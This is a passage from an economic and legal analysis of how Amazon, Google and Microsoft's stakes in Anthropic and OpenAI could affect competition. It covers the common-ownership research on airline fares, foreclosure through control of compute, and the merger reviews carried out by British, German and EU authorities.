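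As a seller of compute, Amazon might prefer the opposite. Suppose a price war halves the profit on each customer and doubles the number of customers. The developers' total profits, and so the return on Amazon's shares, stay the same, while its compute sales could double. Investors that sell computing capacity may therefore welcome a price war that would hurt a shareholder with no other business. (An owner of several developers would also bear more of the harm that one of them did to the others, which could matter in a race that puts safety at risk.)

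Amazon would still need a way to act on either preference. It cannot vote on Anthropic's prices, but it can decide what it charges each developer for compute and how it presents their models to customers.

### The dispute over airline fares

Economists call a shareholder in several competing firms a common owner. Most of the evidence on common ownership concerns fund managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard.

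Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2017), in *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, studied US airlines from 2001 to 2014. They treated each route as a separate market and asked whether fares rose as the ownership of the airlines flying it overlapped more. They compared changes within the same route and airline, which let them rule out many other explanations, such as fuel prices.

Their measure extends the usual index of market concentration, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. For each pair of airlines, they added the product of the two market shares and the weight that one airline would give the other's profits because of their common shareholders. If two airlines each had half of a route and valued the other's profits at half as much as their own, this would add 2,500 points on a scale that ends at 10,000. The actual additions were more than ten times the increase that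 American regulators, under their merger guidelines at the time, presumed likely to strengthen market power.

Azar and colleagues estimated that fares on the average route were 3 to 7 percent higher than they would have been if the airlines had separate owners. That is a large effect in an industry whose average net profit margin was 4 percent in 2015. Passenger numbers fell as common ownership rose, so it is unlikely that the link with higher fares arose only because funds bought shares in airlines whose routes were becoming more popular.

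BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another fund manager, Barclays Global Investors, provided another test of whether common ownership raises fares. Airline shares made up only a small part of the two portfolios, so BlackRock is unlikely to have made the purchase because of expected fares. The purchase increased common ownership more on some routes than on others. Estimates from this event alone suggest that common ownership as a whole raised fares by 10 to 12 percent, and that the purchase itself added about half a percent.

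Azar and colleagues suggest that fund managers may have failed to press airlines to compete harder, leaving executives to enjoy a "quiet life", without ever having to tell them to stop competing. Schmalz, Ederer and colleagues propose executive pay as another route in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives*. Managers whose pay depends strongly on performance work harder to cut costs, and lower costs lead to lower prices. Strong performance pay therefore suits the owner of a single firm better than an owner of several competitors.

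Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, argued that the link between common ownership and fares was probably spurious. The measure of common ownership also includes market shares, which can change together with fares for reasons unrelated to shareholders. The link remained large when they replaced only the ownership data with placebo data, but disappeared when they replaced only the market shares.

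They also questioned how the original study measured control. It assumed that shareholders exert control only through votes, but they can also talk to managers or threaten to sell. When Dennis and colleagues allowed for this, the link became statistically insignificant. The original study also assumed that shareholders kept full control of an airline operating under bankruptcy protection, and a full claim on its profits. At least one major airline was in that position in half of the quarters studied, and the link became much weaker without the assumption.

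In *A Refutation of “Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry”* (2022), Azar and colleagues identified a flaw in the placebo test. Suppose two airlines each have half the market on a route and one leaves. The critics set the departing airline's market share to zero but left the other's at 50 percent, so the shares no longer added up to 100 percent. Their ownership measure therefore fell whenever an airline left, even if no stock had changed hands.

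Azar and colleagues built another version of their ownership measure that tracks only airlines present in two consecutive quarters. This version had almost no correlation with market shares, and a 0.1 increase in it was associated with fares about 0.6 to 0.85 percent higher. When they used only this variation in ownership, the estimated effect was larger than in their original study.

The reply is convincing on the placebo test, but even a corrected test cannot show how a fund with a small stake gets airline managers to act in its interest. O'Brien (2019), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, argues that economists have not settled how ownership turns into control and that the empirical work is only loosely connected to theory. His objection deserves some weight because Azar and colleagues used a version of the concentration index he developed with Salop. According to his consulting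 firm, Bates White, he and Keith Waehrer also found a significant risk that this method would show a link between common ownership and prices where none exists.

The effect may also depend on who the common owners are. *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* links higher fares to shareholders that airlines share with each other, and lower fares to shareholders they share with firms in other industries. Holdings by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street were associated with lower fares, while those of other common owners were associated with higher ones. A possible reason is that an investor with shares across the whole economy also owns part of the airlines' business customers. Platform companies are in a similar position when they buy a developer's models for their own products, because higher model prices would raise their costs.

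The dispute over control matters less for the investors' own AI models than for airlines. BlackRock can affect fares only through the managers of companies it partly owns, whereas Amazon sets the price of its Nova models itself. In competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, Amazon's position is closer to BlackRock's, but its shares in Anthropic carry no votes. The airline studies are therefore a poor guide to the size of any effect on AI prices.

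### When part-ownership encourages research

Developers compete through new models as well as prices, and a stake in a rival can lead an investor to do more research. Suppose a platform could spend $10 million on a research project that would earn it $9 million, and a rival developer would gain $5 million by learning from the results. A platform with no stake in the developer would reject the project, but one with a 27 percent stake would count $1.35 million of the developer's gain as its own and go ahead.

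The stake discourages research when the platform's gain comes at the developer's expense. If a project would earn the platform $11 million before costs and reduce the developer's sales by $5 million, a platform with no shares in the developer would approve it at any cost below $11 million. A platform with a 27 percent stake would also subtract $1.35 million for its share of the developer's loss, so it would reject the project if it cost more than $9.65 million.

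*Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* (López and Vives, 2019) analyses this trade-off in a model of firms that do research to reduce their costs. The effect of overlapping ownership depends on spillovers, the extent to which one firm's research also benefits its rivals. When spillovers are low, more overlapping ownership reduces both research and output. At intermediate levels, it increases research, which lowers production costs, but still reduces output. When spillovers are high, it increases both.

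Overlapping ownership can therefore make society better off if spillovers are large enough. The case for it is weaker if only customers' interests count, because part of the benefit goes to the firms as profit. López and Vives (2017) noted in an earlier version of their paper that overlapping ownership is much less desirable by this standard, even in markets with many firms.

Data on American companies fit this account. In their paper *Innovation*, Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2024) found that the link between common ownership and innovation becomes more positive when firms use similar technology and less positive when they sell similar products. They reported that the results held when they used only the ownership changes caused by BlackRock's 2009 purchase. The paper's later journal version makes this claim for only some of the results.

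Platform companies and developers are close in both technology and product markets. They use similar methods, and spillovers increase when an investor can see a developer's source code or a developer helps improve the investor's chips. However, Gemini and Claude compete for many of the same customers, so a better Gemini would take sales from Anthropic. Overlapping ownership is more likely to encourage research on chips and efficient training, which both companies can use, than research on features meant to win customers from the other.

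### Have the investors competed less hard?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all continue to develop competing models, as NDTV Profit notes. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts only that a platform will compete somewhat less hard than it would without the stake and the contracts. In the worked example, the platform still loses between $7.57 and $9.56 with each customer who leaves, so it has a strong reason to keep building models.

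An investor that competed less hard with the developer might charge more for its own models than their cost and quality would otherwise support. It might spend less on a model that competes directly with the developer's, or delay its release. Its sales staff might also recommend the developer's model to customers who would have accepted the investor's own.

The executives in the FTC's documents who saw little sense in paying for both an internal model and an outside developer came close to describing a weaker incentive to compete. But a company with no shares in the developer might reach the same conclusion simply because the outside model was better or cheaper, and the FTC's staff did not try to measure whether competition had weakened.

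Researchers could adapt the airline method by treating coding, customer service and image generation as separate markets. They would compare an investor's prices and launches in markets where the developer is strong with those in markets where it hardly competes, before and after the investor's stake changes. But most increases in these stakes came with new supply contracts, so the effect of the shares would be hard to separate from that of the contracts. Investors also put in more money when they expect the developer to do well, and that expectation could affect their own product plans even if their stake didn't change.

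A fall in an investor's stake would be easier to study if the contract terms stayed the same, but the expected effect may be too small to detect. Microsoft's share of OpenAI fell from about 27 to 24 percent in the year to September 2026. In the worked example, a fall of that size reduces the return on a lost customer by nine cents.

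## Do the deals shut out other developers or keep more of them in business?

Platform companies control chips, data centres and cloud marketplaces that every developer needs, including developers they have no stake in. Economists use the term foreclosure when a company denies rivals an input or a route to customers, or makes either more expensive for them. A platform company could do this to an unconnected developer to help its partner, or to the partner to help its own model. Defenders of the deals argue that they have increased competition, because OpenAI and Anthropic could not have challenged Google and Meta without the investment.

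### How an investor could shut out a developer

Foreclosure works only if the developer cannot easily buy elsewhere, and compute is often hard to find at short notice. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. In the third quarter of 2026 its customers wanted more than it had booked, so it bought $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments. The company said this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). These purchases and a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation programme turned the previous quarter's operating profit into a $567 million loss. A smaller developer that cannot commit billions of dollars years ahead may have to pay such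 prices for all its compute.

When a cloud company reserves years of capacity for its partner, less may remain for other buyers, even if it refuses no one. Anthropic secured about 10 gigawatts in the summer of 2026, according to Hindustan Times. Some of that capacity would not exist without Anthropic's orders, so the effect on other developers depends on whether suppliers can expand. Anthropic writes in its prospectus that the chipmaker TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand. At those times, extra chips for one developer leave fewer for other buyers.

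A platform also needs a motive to refuse a developer on purpose, because it gives up a paying customer. In the worked example above, the platform makes $1.40 on the compute behind each of a developer's customers. Suppose the platform stops renting to a small, unconnected developer that had the same terms, and the developer loses customers as a result. If one in ten of those customers moves to the platform's own model, on which the platform earns $10 per customer, it gains $1 on average for each customer the developer loses. That is less than the $1.40 it gives up, so the platform loses money by refusing.

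A stake in a leading developer can change whether a platform profits from refusing a small one. The platform earns $2.87 on each of its partner's customers through a 14.7 percent stake and a compute contract. If another three in ten of the small developer's customers move to the partner, the platform gains a further $0.86, averaged over all the small developer's customers. This brings its total gain to $1.86, which is enough to make refusing profitable.

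The danger of foreclosure is greater when chips are scarce. The platform then has a stronger motive to refuse a small developer, because it can sell the chips to another buyer without losing even the $1.40. The developer also has a harder time finding another supplier. When chips are plentiful, the platform loses a sale by refusing and achieves little.

Cloud providers can also influence competition through their marketplaces. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that, according to Anthropic, cloud providers could favour their own products through pricing, placement, integration and access to computing capacity. A business that already buys through one cloud account may choose the model that appears first and works with its other software.

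There is little public evidence that any of this has happened. The cloud company said internally in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of startups, but it was describing a shortage of chips. Some buyers would have gone without even if the company had treated everyone alike.

### How much does Anthropic depend on its investors?

Anthropic's prospectus provides the best test of whether an investor could put pressure on its own partner. The share of Anthropic's revenue that came through cloud companies rose from 11 percent in 2023 to about 47 percent in 2025 and 48 percent in the first half of 2026. The figure for the first nine months of 2026 is 44 percent, so the share must have fallen to about 40 percent in the third quarter. That drop weakens the impression that Anthropic's dependence on cloud companies grows every year, though a single quarter is too short to establish a trend.

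The fees may have risen faster than the sales. Reuters calculated that cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar in 2025. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's fees to channel partners, which include the cloud companies, were $2.7 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Sales through the clouds were about $7.8 billion in that period. If the cloud companies received the whole increase, they kept about 35 cents of each dollar, but the true figure is probably lower because the channel partners also include other resellers.

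A high fee can be a sign of bargaining power, and Google does not have to pay it to another company when it sells Gemini on its own cloud. But the fee also gives cloud companies a reason to keep selling Claude. In the worked example, with a 16 percent fee, a Claude customer is worth $6.07 to the platform if they buy through its cloud and $2.87 if they buy directly from Anthropic. The platform earns $10 on a customer of its own model, so driving away Claude customers who buy through its cloud would be profitable only if more than 61 percent of them switched to that model. For customers who buy directly, the threshold is 29 percent.

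Amazon is unlikely to reach either threshold with its Nova models. Google might reach the lower one, because Gemini is a closer substitute for Claude than Nova is. Google therefore has more reason than Amazon to hold back compute, which would hurt all of Anthropic's sales, but it has little reason to hide Claude in its own marketplace.

Google can also use what it sees of Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. It could undercut Anthropic on a particular contract, and it could judge how much more Anthropic can afford to pay for the chips Google supplies.

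Anthropic also buys compute from companies other than its three main cloud investors. The table shows its largest reported commitments. The SpaceX figure comes from Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), and the figure for the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes.

| Supplier | Commitment | Other ties to Anthropic | Source |
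|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Lender; bought shares at the listing | Hindustan Times |
| Google | at least $121.3 billion, to 2033 | Investor, distributor, customer, rival | Rijo |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion, to 2029 | Rival | Infobae |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion, to 2036 | Investor, distributor, customer, rival | Hindustan Times |
| Nscale and Lambda | up to $86 billion, to 2033 and 2034 | – | thezvi |
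| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Investor, distributor, customer, rival | Hindustan Times |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft account for about $276 billion, or 31 percent, of the $900.9 billion that Anthropic has committed. Adding Broadcom brings the share to almost half. Broadcom helps make Google's chips, so some of the leased equipment may also depend on Google.

Anthropic has some protection because its contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable, according to Infobae. An investor would find it hard to take back capacity it has already promised, but it has more freedom over the next order, when it can decide who gets new chips first and at what price.

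Anthropic cannot easily respond by switching providers. It would still owe its minimum payments, and it describes such a move as "costly, time-consuming" and possibly harmful to its efficiency. It is trying to reduce this dependence by designing its own chips. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it also leases chips itself and places them in data centres that other companies run for it.

Customers can move more easily because Claude is available on all three clouds. A business that gets a poor price or an outdated version on one can buy from another, or from Anthropic itself. OpenAI can now also sell through any cloud, including Amazon's. But Amazon has a financial interest in both developers, so its willingness to sell their models is weak evidence of how it would treat a developer in which it has no such interest.

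### Renting from a rival

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX are better evidence of openness, because SpaceX competes with Anthropic through its Grok models and is not known to own any Anthropic shares. Anthropic announced on May 6, 2026 that it would use all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of capacity. SpaceX made the sale even though its chief executive, Elon Musk, had called Claude "misanthropic and evil" three months before the announcement, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports.

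The agreements grew quickly from the original $1.25 billion a month. Reuters reported in September that a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus put the total at $84.5 billion, and by the public filing in October, the total had reached $120.5 billion. The contracts now include part of the newer Colossus II, and Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, probably in December.

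SpaceX may have been willing to rent out Colossus 1 because it had little use for it. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into data transmission delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. If SpaceX could not use the site well, the deal does not show that it would share its best equipment with a rival. This explanation does not fully account for the later addition of Colossus II, though that addition could also mean that SpaceX had built more than Grok needed.

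Anthropic will pay the full $120.5 billion only if both companies keep the contracts until 2029. The periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027. After that, either can leave with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could start to lose the capacity between April and June 2027. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Musk as writing in May that the short term "was our request, not Anthropic's". Under the terms SpaceX had described in June, either company could have left by early November 2026, so the later amendments committed the companies for only a little longer.

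Ninety days' notice is short for a developer that normally books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. If SpaceX gave notice during a shortage, Anthropic might have to ration Claude or buy expensive replacement capacity. A summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts, which circulated in November but which neither company has confirmed, suggested that the arrangement would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite.

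SpaceX would also lose a great deal by cutting Anthropic off. At full delivery, the contracts are worth about $37 billion a year to SpaceX. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, accounted for 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. SpaceX could justify the loss only if it found another tenant or expected Grok to earn more from the chips and from former Claude customers than Anthropic pays in rent.

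Anthropic pays more for this flexibility. Three months of SpaceX's capacity would cost $3.75 billion at the original rate of $1.25 billion a month. If Anthropic counts these contracts as short-term, SpaceX probably supplied most of the $5 billion of expensive compute that Anthropic bought in the third quarter. Capacity from its investors is cheaper and more secure, but those contracts commit Anthropic for up to ten years.

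The SpaceX deal shows that a large buyer can rent from a rival, but Anthropic took all of Colossus 1, which left none for other developers to rent.

### Would OpenAI and Anthropic have come this far without the money?

According to Weber and Renbarger (2025), in *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap*, the main contest in 2024 was between Google and the alliance of OpenAI and Microsoft, with Meta and xAI as wildcards. Anthropic, Mistral of France and Cohere of Canada were among the smaller companies. By September 2025, they write, Anthropic was competing at the top with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Meta, while Mistral and Cohere had become national champions in their home markets.

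Anthropic had received billions of dollars from Amazon and Google by then, far more than any platform company had given Mistral or Cohere. That fits the argument that the deals created a competitor, but investors also choose companies they expect to succeed. Anthropic might have pulled ahead of Mistral with less money, and Amazon might not have invested if Anthropic had looked weaker.

The amount of outside money Anthropic used is a better test of the argument. By the end of June 2026 it had used only about $9.4 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised. That figure had probably reached about $13 billion before positive cash flow in early 2026 reduced it. Amazon alone had paid in $8 billion by the end of 2025, so the platform companies could have covered most of what Anthropic needed before its sales caught up with its costs.

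Other investors could have supplied some of this money, at least later on. In September 2025 Anthropic set out to raise $5 billion and raised $13 billion, naming 19 participants. By then its sales were growing. In 2023, when it had hardly any revenue, Amazon's $4 billion would have been much harder to replace. The claim that the investments kept a rival in business is convincing for the early deals, but much less so for the tens of billions that followed, which mainly helped Anthropic reserve computing capacity. The case that OpenAI also needed the later money is stronger, since its costs in 2025 were more than twice its revenue.

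Customers appear to have benefited from competition among more developers. The research firm Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a given amount of text at the same level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Better chips and methods would have lowered that price even with fewer developers. The companies' price cuts are more direct evidence of competition. OpenAI cut the price of one of its leading models by 80 percent in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 percent in September. No paid model from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic has kept the lead for long.

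But the same money may make it harder for the next company to enter. A developer pays to train a model once, however many customers it has, so a company with more customers has a lower training cost per customer. Economists call a fixed cost like this endogenous when firms choose how much to spend in order to outdo each other. If Amazon's investment allows Anthropic to train a larger model, Google and OpenAI may respond with larger models of their own, and a newcomer would then have to spend more to match any of them. A market like this can end up with very few developers even if no company refuses to supply another.

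Strategic investors also offer little protection against a general slump. The International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI proves less profitable than expected: share prices would fall, debts would become harder to repay and promised revenue would not arrive. Amazon and Google would suffer all three just when Anthropic most needed their help.

### Developers without a large platform investor

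The strongest challenge from outside these alliances comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. According to the research institute Epoch AI, as cited by TechCentral.ie, open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Any company with suitable chips can run an open-weight model, so American cloud companies cannot keep customers from using one by leaving it out of their marketplaces.

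Still, four months is a long time in this market. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old. By the time an open model catches up with a new version of Claude, that version may already be past most of its best-earning period.

A developer's models can be widely used without earning enough to pay for its next training run. On Vercel, a platform that sends developers' requests to different AI models, open models processed more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending, which left slightly over a third for all other developers, including OpenAI and Google. Vercel's customers can switch models easily and may not be typical, so open models could have a smaller share elsewhere.

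These developers are not all independent of platform companies either. The Chinese cloud company Alibaba owns a large stake in Moonshot, and Microsoft made a small investment in Mistral in 2024. Moonshot's success therefore shows that a developer can compete without an American platform company, but not that it can compete without any platform company.

Smaller American developers face a harder problem if they want to train their own frontier models. Suppliers want long commitments from buyers who can pay, and even Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade. A startup without a wealthy backer will find it harder to borrow and will probably pay more for its chips. It can avoid most of the cost by adapting an open model for a particular use, such as legal work or customer service. It would then compete with OpenAI and Anthropic for some of their customers, but it would depend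 on Moonshot or another developer to keep releasing models good enough to build on.

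## What have competition authorities decided about the deals?

Competition authorities can block a merger or attach conditions to it, but only if the deal legally counts as a merger. Buying a minority stake often doesn't, because the legal test is whether control of the company changes. The law also exempts many deals for companies with few local sales, and OpenAI and Anthropic had few when they first received large investments.

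### When a stake counts as a merger

The European Commission can review a deal that gives the buyer control, meaning decisive influence over the other company's strategy, if the companies' sales exceed certain thresholds. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, needs to find only a "material competitive influence", which is a lower standard than control. The authority can also review the purchase of a company with low sales if the price exceeds €400 million and the company has substantial operations in Germany.

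Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recognises three levels of control. Material influence is the ability to affect a company's commercial policy, de facto control is the ability to determine it, and legal control usually comes with a majority of the votes. A move to a higher level counts as a new merger.

The deal must also meet one of two size tests. In 2024, either the target needed UK sales above £70 million, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25 percent of a product or service in the UK and the deal had to increase that share. The CMA normally has four months to act after a deal closes and becomes public.

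In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to report large purchases of voting shares before completing them. The act exempts an investor that ends up with no more than 10 percent of the votes and buys "solely for the purpose of investment", with no intention of taking part in basic business decisions. A platform company would struggle to use this exemption, because the agencies don't consider a company's competitor to be a passive investor in it.

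The platform companies had other reasons not to file. Weber and Levesque, in *Cloud service-AI partnerships*, cite a Bloomberg report that Microsoft's investment did not amount to control and that OpenAI was exempt as a nonprofit. Google and Amazon had bought Anthropic convertible notes, which need no filing until the holder converts them. Since these notes convert into non-voting shares, conversion might not require a filing either.

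Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, criticised the cloud companies for structuring the deals to avoid the reporting rules. She also stressed that a partnership can harm competition even if the companies were not required to report it. The agencies can challenge such a deal, but they must find out about it themselves and may have to undo it after the companies have begun working together.

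### Five decisions in Britain

The CMA examined five AI deals in 2024 and 2025. It found that it had the power to review only one of them, which it cleared.

| Deal | Decision | Influence or control | Size test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No material influence | Not considered |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Microsoft took over part of the business | Met on share of supply |
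| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Left open | Not met |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | Sales too low; share of supply left open |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no de facto control | Left open |

Mistral was the simplest case. Microsoft had bought €15 million of convertible bonds, which would have converted into a stake of less than 1 percent, and had no seat on the board. Mistral had also promised to buy compute from Microsoft and offer its main models on Azure. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) accepts that such contracts can confer material influence if they make a developer dependent on one supplier, but Mistral bought most of its compute elsewhere and also sold its models through other platforms.

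Google's stake in Anthropic was much larger, but it carried no votes and no right to appoint a director. Google had a right to consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but the CMA reasoned in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that other investors had similar rights and might not want the same things as Google. Anthropic also bought most of its compute from Amazon in 2023. Internal documents showed a great deal of contact between Google and Anthropic, but most of it was technical, and the CMA found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests.

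The reasoning is persuasive for decisions on which Google and Amazon disagree, such as whose chips Anthropic should use, but weaker where their interests align. For instance, both sell their own models, so both might prefer Anthropic to charge more for Claude. The CMA assessed each investor separately and did not consider what the two could achieve if they gave the same advice.

Authorities can also easily miss such terms. Google's consultation rights came from a side letter that the companies first signed in October 2022, but the CMA did not learn of them until April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon's investment.

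Amazon had similar consultation rights. Anthropic also had to notify Amazon of any potential change of control so that Amazon could make a counteroffer. According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, these and other terms together might have given Amazon material influence. The CMA did not need to decide whether they did, because Anthropic's UK sales were no more than £70 million and the two companies did not together supply 25 percent of any relevant product or service in the UK.

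The CMA had the power to review Microsoft's deal with Inflection, in which Microsoft hired nearly all of the company's staff in March 2024 and licensed its technology. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* treats the deal as a takeover because the team and its know-how let Microsoft continue Inflection's work. The CMA counted ChatGPT as a Microsoft product because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. This put Microsoft and Inflection's combined share of UK chatbot visits above 25 percent, although Inflection's chatbot, Pi, added no more than five percentage points.

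The CMA then concluded that the deal would not substantially lessen competition, because Pi had few users and rivals could easily copy the features that distinguished it. The CMA therefore made a full competition assessment, at this first stage, of a deal in which Microsoft hired a team, but it never made one of Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI.

### Why Microsoft's influence over OpenAI escaped review

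The CMA opened its OpenAI inquiry in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and reinstated him within days. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and OpenAI's staff in the meantime, and the CMA wanted to know whether this showed that Microsoft now controlled OpenAI.

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) dates Microsoft's material influence over OpenAI to 2019. OpenAI sold nothing in the UK then, and the CMA saw no reason to investigate. By the time ChatGPT succeeded, the deadline for reviewing the 2019 investment had passed. During the inquiry, Microsoft acknowledged that it had material influence. This helped its case, because the CMA could then intervene only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

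OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither kind of power over it, but later described how Microsoft could put pressure on it through five critical inputs, which the published text does not name. The CMA did find that Microsoft could use its control of compute to exert a high degree of influence over OpenAI. It also said that in 2023 OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a collaboration involving another company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead.

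Other evidence suggested that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. OpenAI reached an agreement with Apple, raised money from new investors and, from January 2025, could buy some of its compute elsewhere. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal, and most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to resign unless he returned. The CMA concluded that Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's policy, although it had a "high degree of material influence" over it.

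The law firm Macfarlanes notes that the partnership changed during the inquiry and potentially in response to it. If so, the CMA may have helped to reduce Microsoft's influence over OpenAI without ruling against it. But OpenAI needed more compute than Microsoft was supplying, so the companies had a strong reason to change the contract anyway.

Critics argued that government pressure on regulators to support economic growth may have influenced the CMA, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. The timing is consistent with this, but the CMA's published reasoning does not depend on it. Under the CMA's guidance, de facto control requires the power to determine policy, and the Apple agreement and the new investors are evidence that Microsoft did not have that power over OpenAI. The CMA also wrote that its decision did not mean the partnership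 raised no competition concerns.

None of the five published texts addresses whether an investor could lead a developer to take greater risks with safety. They define the policy an investor must influence as the company's behaviour in the marketplace, and the CMA would next have considered whether competition suffered. The Microsoft decision mentions safety work in passing, in OpenAI's statement that it alone decides how to divide its resources among research and training, safety work and commercial products. The CMA made no finding about how much OpenAI spent on safety or whether Microsoft had tried to change that amount.

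### Findings in Germany and the European Union

Like the British authority, the Bundeskartellamt could not review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI because the investment came too early. According to LexBlog, the German authority found in November 2023, two days before Altman's dismissal, that Microsoft had gained material competitive influence but that the companies did not have to notify the partnership. OpenAI had no substantial operations in Germany when Microsoft first acquired that influence.

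The European Commission applied its stricter test of control. Fortune (2024) reported that the Commission saw no need for a formal investigation because the partnership fell short of a takeover. In June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said the Commission would ask Microsoft whether exclusivity clauses in the contract could harm competitors. That question fell under ordinary antitrust rules, which apply to contracts even when nobody has gained control.

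The Inflection deal was not reviewed under merger rules in Germany or the EU because Inflection was small. The Bundeskartellamt (2024) found that hiring all of Inflection's staff, together with the agreements on financing and intellectual property, amounted to a merger, but Inflection had only minor operations in Germany. The deal also fell below the EU's thresholds for review. *European Commission notes withdrawal of Member States’ referral requests* (Agence Europe, 2024) reports that seven member states had asked the Commission to examine the deal anyway, but withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled on Illumina's purchase of the cancer-testing company Grail. The court had decided that the Commission cannot accept such a request from a country whose own law gives it no power to review the deal.

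### Did the authorities look again?

Since early 2025 the authorities have paid more attention to cloud markets, which are largely the source of the investors' power over developers. In January 2025 the CMA provisionally found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had strong positions in the supply of computing for AI, and that their partnerships with developers might affect competition in that market. Its final decision in July recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would allow the CMA to impose rules on how they treat customers.

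The European Commission opened investigations in November 2025 into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's rulebook for the largest platforms. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had already brought Microsoft under a similar German law in September 2024, citing the company's work with OpenAI as part of its strength in AI (Bundeskartellamt, 2024). These rules don't require a merger, so an authority can act on a contract that gives the investor no new control.

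In the United States, the FTC's 2024 study was not a merger review. Bloomberg reported in March 2025 that the agency was continuing a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft under its new chairman, Andrew Ferguson. Weber and Levesque thought the Trump administration's emphasis on American leadership in AI was changing the FTC's priorities, which left the study's significance uncertain.

There is less evidence of a second review of the investments themselves. As of June 2026, the last entry on the page for the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) was the text published in April 2025. As of January 2026, the page for the CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024) listed no steps after the November 2024 decision. A new inquiry would probably have its own page, so these pages do not rule one out.

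The case for reviewing OpenAI again is weak, since Microsoft has lost its exclusive rights and its share has fallen. The case for reviewing Anthropic is stronger, because it would almost certainly now meet the size test that ended the Amazon inquiry. Britain raised the sales threshold for that test to £100 million in January 2025, but Anthropic would now exceed it even if only 1 percent of its revenue came from the UK.

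The CMA would then have to decide whether Amazon already had material influence over Anthropic, a question it left open in 2024. If Amazon did, only a move to de facto control would count as a new merger, and Amazon's shares carry no votes that could give it that control. If Amazon instead gained material influence through the April 2026 deal, the CMA would normally have had only until about August to act. An increase in Amazon's stake does not in itself restart the process.

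American law raises a similar question about whether Microsoft had to make a merger filing when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Microsoft received about 27 percent of a company that issues ordinary shares, so OpenAI's old nonprofit exemption may no longer have applied. Merger filings are confidential in the United States, so outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft made one.

### Proposals for changing the rules

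Some officials want merger law to cover more deals. Andreas Mundt, the Bundeskartellamt's president, has proposed lowering the German price threshold from €400 million to €300 million and counting a target's potential or future business in Germany, according to the law firm Noerr. The second change matters more for AI, because Inflection had too little business in Germany to meet the current test. PYMNTS's *ACM* reports that the Dutch authority wants a new power to examine deals like Inflection's. This power would also let it refer them to the European Commission.

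Wider review could delay money that a young developer needs quickly, such as Amazon's first investment in Anthropic. Investors might also offer less if they had to wait for approval in several countries. Noerr warns that counting future business would make it harder to foresee which deals need approval. A short review limited to large investments that come with supply or distribution contracts would reduce the delay and the uncertainty. But an authority would still have to predict how important a small developer might become, and the review would miss a supply contract signed years after the investment.

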